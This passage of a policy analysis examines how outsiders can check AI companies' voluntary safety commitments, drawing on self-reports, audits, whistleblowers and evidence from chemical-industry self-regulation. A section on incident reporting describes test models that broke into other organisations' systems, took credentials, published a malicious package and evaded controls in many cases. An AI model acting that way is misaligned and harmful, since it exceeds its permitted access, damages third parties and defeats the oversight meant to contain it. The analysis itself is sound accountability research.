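In other cases a company says it has met a commitment in a way that the graders do not accept. Meta said it had met the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required something beyond public disclosure for information sharing. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but got no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. In Transformer, Meta answered the criticism that it did not test whether its models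 could copy themselves by pointing to its tests for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-copying. The White House text specifically mentions self-replication, so Meta offered a substitute for what it had promised.

Some evidence suggests that companies care about the grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had shown almost no interest in it at first. But Tegmark has a stake in the index's success. In the latest round, more than half of the companies replied, but xAI, for the first time, did not.

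### Comparing versions of a policy

A company can replace a promise on its website in minutes. Readers of the new page may not realise there was an older one, so watchdogs need to have saved a copy before the change.

Software can do much of this work. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML, 2026) has announced a Transparency Hub that automatically detects and downloads new versions of companies' policy documents. Users can search old and current versions and compare policies across companies. The Midas Project runs a more specialised service, Watchtower, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.

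Once a watchdog has both versions of a company's commitments, it can establish which words changed and roughly when. The company can hardly dispute these facts, and false alarms about them should be rare. The comparison also helps to distinguish a breach from a revision. If a company released a model on 1 May, a promise it deleted on 10 May still applied to the release, but one it deleted on 20 April did not. In the second case the release was not a breach, although people who had relied on the promise may still feel cheated.

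Deciding whether a change matters takes more work than detecting it. Companies correct typing errors, reorganise pages and merge documents, and a sentence that disappears from one policy may turn up in another. An automatic alert for every edit would make the few important changes hard to find. Someone who understands the policy has to read the alerts, and may misjudge which changes matter.

Comparing texts also can't show that a company has abandoned a commitment in practice but left it on its website. A watchdog can detect that only by looking at what the company does.

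### Checking each release against the promise

Outsiders can check a company's commitments when it releases a new model, because many of them apply at that moment. A watchdog can list what the safety framework in force on the release date required, look in the system card for the promised tests and safeguards, and ask the company about anything missing.

The Midas Project's Watchtower works this way. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the group's newsletter, describes a check on Google, whose framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The group asked about one such update in February 2026. Google first replied that evaluations of an earlier model applied, and later said it had also run additional ones.

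Asking the company first takes little effort and reduces false alarms, because the company may have published the missing document somewhere unexpected. But as the exchange with Google also shows, a watchdog has no way to verify a company's claim that it ran the tests internally. The watchdog can report little more than that the company published no results.

Google's promise is also imprecise, because people can disagree about whether an increase in performance is "material". Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released. When the watchdog and the company publish different interpretations, readers have to decide which to believe.

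The Midas Project both monitors AI companies and campaigns against them, and it describes mobilising employees and customers to press for change. Campaigning gives it a way to penalise a company once it has found a breach, which a purely academic group may lack, but it also makes it easier for the company to dismiss an accusation as part of a campaign. The group relies on donations, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers, so it cannot be expected to examine every release from every company in depth.

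### Testing the product

Some promises concern what a product does, and outsiders can check these without relying on the company's documents at all.

For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute used safety benchmarks run by outside researchers, including two from Stanford University. These benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks or questions that test such things as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The results are evidence about the model, but they usually can't show that a company broke a promise, because few companies have promised a particular score. xAI is an exception. Its framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on one benchmark. But Gallagher reports that when critics accused xAI of exceeding that limit, the company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

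A poor result also doesn't prove that the company skipped its own tests. A company whose model gives dangerous advice after release may have tested it carefully and missed the problem. Good behavior doesn't prove that the company tested the model either, since it may have just been lucky.

Watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, is easier to test. Companies scored higher on this commitment than on any other in the White House study, averaging 92%, but that average is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to companies that made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. The study also based its scores on documents and did not test the watermarks. Amazon, for example, earned a point for stating that every image and video made with Nova carries a watermark.

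An auditor could test the claim that every Nova image has a watermark by generating images and running them through a tool that detects it. A single unmarked image would disprove the claim. If all 100 images in a random sample had the watermark, the true failure rate could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The auditor would also need to crop and compress the images, as people do before posting them online. They would also need to try the tool on ordinary photographs, because a detector that classed every picture as AI-generated would otherwise get a perfect score.

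The same approach works for labels on social media. An auditor can upload images known to be AI-generated and count how many the platform labels. This would measure the platform's conduct directly, but only for the kinds of images and accounts in the sample.

Outside groups used a test of this kind to monitor compliance with the European Union's voluntary code of conduct on online hate speech. They notified platforms of posts they considered illegal and counted how many the platforms removed. Repeating the test can show whether a platform is improving. But the removal rate is not a compliance rate, because a platform that leaves a post up may have ignored the notice, or may have reviewed the post and concluded that it was legal. Someone has to examine the disputed posts to tell which happened.

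Outsiders can run these tests because they can observe the promised conduct. Like any other user, an auditor can generate an image or report a post. The only comparable test of how a company guards its model weights would be to try to steal them.

### What remains out of reach

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Some secrecy about security is justified, since publishing details of a company's defences would help thieves. The Seoul commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, allow companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk. But Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had published something on each of their three weight-security indicators, which suggests the others could disclose more.

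A system card may describe an internal safety test and give its result, but outsiders usually can't see how hard the testers tried, which results the company left out, or whether managers cut the work short. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said in Transformer that even when companies claim to have done comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't know exactly what they are testing for", and that the public doesn't learn the results either.

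Computing budgets are harder still to check. If a company promises its safety researchers 10% of its computing power, an outsider can verify this only by knowing the company's total computing power, how much of it the researchers received, and which projects the company counted as safety research. Companies do not normally publish this information. The researchers' published papers are a poor substitute, because a team can produce many papers with little computing power or use a lot of it on work that fails.

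Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to check, because most of the methods above depend on a release, and without one there may be no system card to read or product to test. Staff may use such a model to write code or carry out research for months before the public hears of it. The Future of Life Institute asked three questions about internal use in its survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, and the institute could not verify the answers it received from other companies.

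## Why can a company's own reports not settle the question?

When outsiders cannot observe what a company does, they have to rely on its self-reports, meaning its own accounts of whether it kept its commitments. These reports may contain lies, but they can also mislead when every sentence in them is true.

### Companies choose what to report

In the 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections, for example, the signatories promised "transparency to the public", but nothing obliged them to report at set times. Soon after the accord, the Brennan Center (2024) asked each company to report monthly figures, including how many staff worked full time on identifying AI-generated material, how much of it the company had removed, and how many moderators spoke the languages of countries holding elections.

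A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported. The accord's 27 signatories had been given three opportunities to describe their progress. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked what they had done, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half provided an update for the accord's website that September. In December the Brennan Center sent its own request, and 12 companies answered. Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Fewer companies may have responded after May because they were tired of the questions, but they may also have taken Warner's request more seriously than the think tank's because he could write laws.

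On average, the companies addressed 66.4% of the accord's eight commitments, and 75% in their replies to Warner. These percentages measure whether a company discussed a commitment, not whether it kept it. To judge the substance, the Brennan Center rated each company on each commitment, using the company's best answer from the three occasions. It accepted every claim as true and excused companies from commitments that did not fit their business. For example, it did not expect ARM, a processor designer, to have a policy on deceptive content. Even so, it rated a substantial share of the commitments as only partly met because the companies had given too little detail.

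X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not say how they looked for them. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative without explaining what it had contributed. Google was much more specific, reporting, for example, a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

The Brennan Center often could not verify even the detailed answers. The accord gave no outside group a right to audit the companies, and without agreed measures, each company described its work in its own way.

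A gap in a company's report may hide a failure, but it may also have an innocent cause. A commitment may not apply to the company's products, or a small company may have nobody to write the report. If all readers treated every gap as an admission of failure, any company with good results would have a strong reason to publish them, and only the worst performers would stay silent. But readers can't tell companies with innocent reasons from the ones with something to hide, so a weak performer can leave out its failures with little penalty.

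### Companies judge their own test results

A company that publishes all its test results still has to decide what they mean. This judgment matters most for danger thresholds, where an unwelcome finding can be very expensive.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full time to work mainly on its framework. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, he said Anthropic's earlier policy had put it under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. He also said he did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

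The first statement is fairly credible because it reflects badly on his employer, although it also supported his case for dropping the commitment to pause. The second is weaker evidence because it is his opinion of his own colleagues' decisions, and pressure can distort a series of close decisions without making any one of them unreasonable. Suppose a company tests ten models, each of which independently has an even chance of having crossed a threshold, and declares all ten safe. Each decision would be defensible, but the chance that all ten were correct would be about one in a thousand.

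Close decisions of this kind do occur. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of a model helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

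Anthropic chose caution despite the uncertainty in that case, so commercial pressure does not always prevail. But those protections were achievable, whereas the next level was generally understood to require defences against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the thresholds for that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. A finding that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have harmed the company far more than it had in 2025.

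Karnofsky argues that a company can assess risk more honestly if its conclusion does not trigger "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences". Anthropic's new Risk Reports follow this approach and are meant to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on a critic's reply that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed, though gracefully, because the company noticed. Both arguments have force, since removing the penalty for an unwelcome finding makes the finding more likely to be honest but also defeats much of its purpose.

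A company's report may also lack enough evidence to support its conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but because of evidence that had emerged since the report, including the results of its own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on the evidence in the original report. A reader without METR's other evidence would therefore have had good reason to doubt a conclusion that METR thought was correct. METR also recommended that Anthropic improve its survey of how staff use its models, with a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

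### Companies cannot report what they have not noticed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the incidents in Anthropic's tests takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that models it was testing compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
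| Late July | Anthropic searches its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and finds its incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that three of its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded |

The April incidents had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months. The company had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. At one organisation, a model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another model published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

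If Anthropic had published a list of all known incidents in June, the list would have left these out, and the company would have sincerely believed it was complete. The threat of a reputational penalty could not have made Anthropic report incidents it didn't know about. Such a threat can even discourage a company from looking, because a thorough search of its records will turn up more incidents to disclose.

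A company can also notice an incident and misunderstand it. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face case mainly as a cybersecurity breach. It later concluded that the case was part of a broader pattern of models resorting to unacceptable strategies to complete hard tasks. A report written before then might have described the break-in accurately but left out its significance for AI safety.

These incidents alone do not show that either company broke a commitment. Both had reduced or removed their normal safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked the incidents. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Brinsa relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had evaded controls or tried to. Most of these caused no known harm, many were failed attempts, and in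 some the testers were trying to provoke such behaviour. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will record many incidents even if its models rarely misbehave, so readers also need to know the number of tests.

Rules for incident reporting can reduce this problem a little. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to look for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report them. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and explain the timeline, the harm and the root cause. In late 2025 the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, although OpenAI said it had internal plans for responding to them.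 Outside reports might not have exposed Anthropic's incidents any sooner, because two of the affected organisations were unaware of them.

### Weak programmes attract weak performers

When a whole industry relies on self-reports, it also matters which companies sign up. A company with poor practices has the most to gain from a respectable label, and if nobody checks its reports, it has to do little to get one.

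The best evidence comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Members chose their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent violator, but at the time of the first major study it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

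*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members between 1987 and 1996. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The emissions figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which facilities above a certain size must report each year.

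King and Lenox first adjusted emissions for toxicity, weighting each chemical based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency response, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and classified it as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted or clean if it emitted less.

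Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. So were large firms and firms whose names or brands business students recognised, which fits the idea that companies joined to protect their reputations. In the main analysis, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox then used a stricter method, which compares each firm with itself before and after it joins or leaves the programme. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this method had little data to draw on. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

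The study does not prove that the programme attracted dirty firms. The founding participants had already joined the association, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the question of who joins, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They relied on the fact that firms decide whether to join, while pollution occurs at individual plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then becomes cheaper for the whole company, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If the company joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated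 to conditions in Louisiana. Researchers can use differences in membership that arise this way to separate the effect of the programme from the characteristics of the plants in it. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

The working paper for this study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a slightly smaller sample of 2,735 plants and shows how badly a truthful industry report could have misled the public. Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants, compared with 2.6% at non-members' plants. The association could have published those figures as proof of success. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with equivalent plants outside the programme, they found that membership had not reduced pollution on average. In several versions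 of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution relative to plant size by 7–9%, which is more than the industry's improvement in a typical year. The results also suggested that firms which found it harder to cut pollution were more likely to join.

Responsible Care may have worked better for safety than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and reached a more favourable conclusion. One possible reason is that a company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution. The safety risks that worry AI researchers most would also fall largely on outsiders, so the pollution results are probably the closer comparison.

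The association later introduced outside certification and made it compulsory for all members in 2005. The two pollution studies can't show whether this changed the result, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. King has since argued that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. That is encouraging, but King has a stake in the matter, and the report's credit does not measure the effect of certification. Any such effect would also be hard to interpret, because if the prospect of inspection led the dirtiest firms to leave, the remaining members would look cleaner even if no plant had improved.

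The lesson for AI is limited, because most leading American developers have signed the main pledges and few comparable companies remain outside them. But the risk of what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen" still applies. When careful and careless companies make the same promise and publish similar accounts of how they kept it, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart.

### What self-reports are good for

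King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because each facility had reported its own figures to the Toxic Release Inventory. These figures were useful because both members and non-members had to report the same chemicals, in the same units, every year. King and Lenox write that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible".

A written report also commits a company to an account that others can later contradict. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey because the company had described it. Published reports can affect decisions inside the company too. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic published a report on its 2025 safeguards, people who wanted to relax them were often told that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thought this discouraged changes that would increase risk but did not completely rule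 them out.

A company can report on things that outsiders cannot see. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and must explain why the company chose to go ahead. But Anthropic decides which internal models qualify, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and its policy requires an independent review only under narrow conditions.

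A false report can also create legal trouble. Brinsa notes that the US Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them to consumers. On 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, although it has not accused them of wrongdoing. The prospect of liability gives companies a reason to check their statements before publishing them, but also a reason to make them vaguer.

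Vagueness is what makes a report hard to check. The statements that companies made in the cases above vary enormously in this respect:

| Type of statement | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that someone else can confirm | Google gave €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers | Ask the fund |
| A count in standard units | A plant released a certain weight of a listed chemical | Compare it with similar plants and earlier years |
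| A judgement with its evidence | Anthropic considered a risk very low, partly because of a staff survey | Assess whether the evidence supports the judgement |
| A general assurance | X's safety teams "remain alert" | Very little |

Reports are easiest to check when they consist mainly of facts and counts and every company answers the same questions. A fixed list also makes omissions visible, especially if a company has to write "none" or "not applicable" and give a reason instead of skipping the item.

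A useful incident form would have the company state when each incident happened, when the company noticed it, which records it searched and how many tests those records covered. A company that answers "none" after checking every transcript makes a much stronger claim than one that has only waited for complaints. The gap between an incident and its discovery, about three months in Anthropic's case, gives outsiders some idea of how long other incidents might go unnoticed.

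## Can employees and outside auditors reveal what companies do not report?

An employee may know that a safety test never took place, even if the company publicly reported it as complete. An external auditor, an outside body that checks a company using access the company grants, may learn this from internal records. But the company has some power over both, because it is the employee's employer and decides what the auditor can see.

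### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on what employees contribute comes from research on fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) identifies who exposed each reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
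| News media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% |

Others, such as stock analysts and investors who bet against the company, exposed the rest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) concluded in their draft that detecting fraud "takes a village", because no single group found most of it. The version that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2010 has slightly different figures, with employees at 17% and auditors at 10%.

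People whose job was to find fraud exposed only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened the rules on company accounts and audits. Afterwards they exposed slightly more than half. The increase suggests that people in these jobs do better when the law gives them clearer duties, though the study covers only a couple of years after the change.

In the published study, 82% of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly as a result. Business Ethics (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception is fraud against the US government, where the law allows an insider to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills,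 employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were unavailable.

Dyck and colleagues also found that these rewards did not increase the number of frivolous suits. In the keep-or-break condition, the rewards seem to have raised the chance that a guilty company is accused (q_b) without raising the chance of a false alarm (q_k), which is the kind of change a policy should aim for.

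The study covers only frauds that were discovered, so employees' share of all frauds may be higher or lower. Fraud is also illegal, and it harms investors and customers who want to know about it. But an employee who reveals that an AI company skipped a voluntary safety test may have no crime to report and no recovered money to receive a share of.

### A promise only insiders could check

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over the next four years. Outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise, because OpenAI did not publish the figures.

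In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for more. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

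Even with this information, it is hard to say whether OpenAI had breached the promise. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, it would owe 20 units, only 2% of the later total. A critic who expected a fifth of everything OpenAI owned would be raising a false alarm. The schedule was also unclear. OpenAI would have owed the team about 4 units by May 2024 if it had meant to spread the 20 evenly over four years, but it might have owed almost nothing by then if it had meant to provide most of them in the last year.

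The insiders' accounts are still good evidence that OpenAI was not treating the pledge as binding. If the company had intended to catch up later, it would have had little reason to dissolve the team that was supposed to use the computing power. Without the insiders, the public would probably have learned nothing about the shortfall. But most of them were anonymous and they did not publish usage records, so the public could tell that OpenAI had probably fallen short but not by how much.

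### Agreements that discouraged criticism

People who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Few people would give up that much money to do the same. The employees with the most equity to lose were probably those who had worked there longest and knew the most.

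Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. Altman's statement may well be accurate, but a threat like this can work without being carried out, because the company has nobody to punish if everyone signs.

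In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported on a letter from whistleblowers to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

AI companies have legitimate reasons to use secrecy agreements, such as stopping staff from handing model weights or training methods to a rival. A promise never to criticise the company goes much further, because it covers opinions and facts that have no commercial value. It can hide the existence of a problem as well as the technical details.

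### What protection employees have now

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

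California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, meets some of these demands. It bars developers of the most computationally demanding AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

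SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed that the safety budget had been eliminated would probably not qualify. Those employees are protected only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem, and not if they go to a journalist or a watchdog.

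Since SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks, it protects reports of some broken promises but not others:

| What the employee reports | To whom | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its published safety framework requires | The attorney general | Probably, if the employee works on serious safety risks |
| The company skipped the same test | A journalist | No |
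| The company gave its safety researchers less computing power than it had promised | The attorney general | Only if the employee reasonably believes this creates a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
| The company failed to label AI-generated election videos as it had promised | The attorney general | Probably not |

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California has long protected employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law. Federal law protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, which can pay them 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An employee who believed that OpenAI had used the computing pledge to mislead investors might have qualified, but believing only that the company should have kept its word would not have been enough.

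When a company breaks a promise without breaking the law, an employee's main protection for reporting it is often the company's own policy, which is itself a voluntary commitment. SB 53 also offers no financial reward, although rewards were the deciding factor in the fraud study. An employee who speaks up may keep their job but still damage their career in an industry with only a few leading employers.

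### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Reporting problems is an auditor's job, so auditors don't have to risk their careers to do it. But if a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an honest auditor may lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

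Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. A factory could choose any approved auditor and negotiate the price. A strict auditor therefore risked losing work to a lenient one, and the regulator seldom checked whether the reports were accurate.

The experiment included 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to make three changes:

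1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements at short notice.

In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For particulate matter, the fine dust in a factory's smoke, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, but 59% actually were. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. A lack of skill or good equipment alone does not explain the false reports, because auditing firms that worked under both systems reported honestly under the new one and continued to understate pollution under the old one.

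The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely and could cut off a factory's water and electricity or close it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An AI company that adopted only one might get much less than a third of the benefit. If it paid its auditor through a central fund but still chose the auditor, the auditor would still have a reason to please it. Factory smoke is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and Gujarat had a regulator that could act on the results. Truthful audits might change AI companies' conduct less if nobody could punish the companies for what the auditors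 found.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 White House pledge, did not sign the accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", and said federal legislation might follow. The accord has four layers: technical controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

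The accord goes further than the 2023 pledge, which did not provide for compliance checks, but the companies arrange all four layers themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

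| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

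Anyone will be able to check whether a company has announced a plan by 31 December. The audit commitment is easier to satisfy without achieving much. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor did not start work for months. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

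The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. Because each company will write its own standards, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had met all of them without telling readers whether its models were safe.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, called the arrangement for independent assessments a giant loophole and asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still fair, since rechecking the auditors' work was one of the three reforms in Gujarat.

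### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic had already begun a more ambitious arrangement. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as employees have. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which their role would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

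According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using the company's equipment and internal tools. METR publishes the results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

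METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining training and staffing data, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Depending on the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace.

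Outsiders could not have made this estimate from published documents, and they can't properly check it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they can seldom learn from a company's own report. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which could plausibly be read in several ways.

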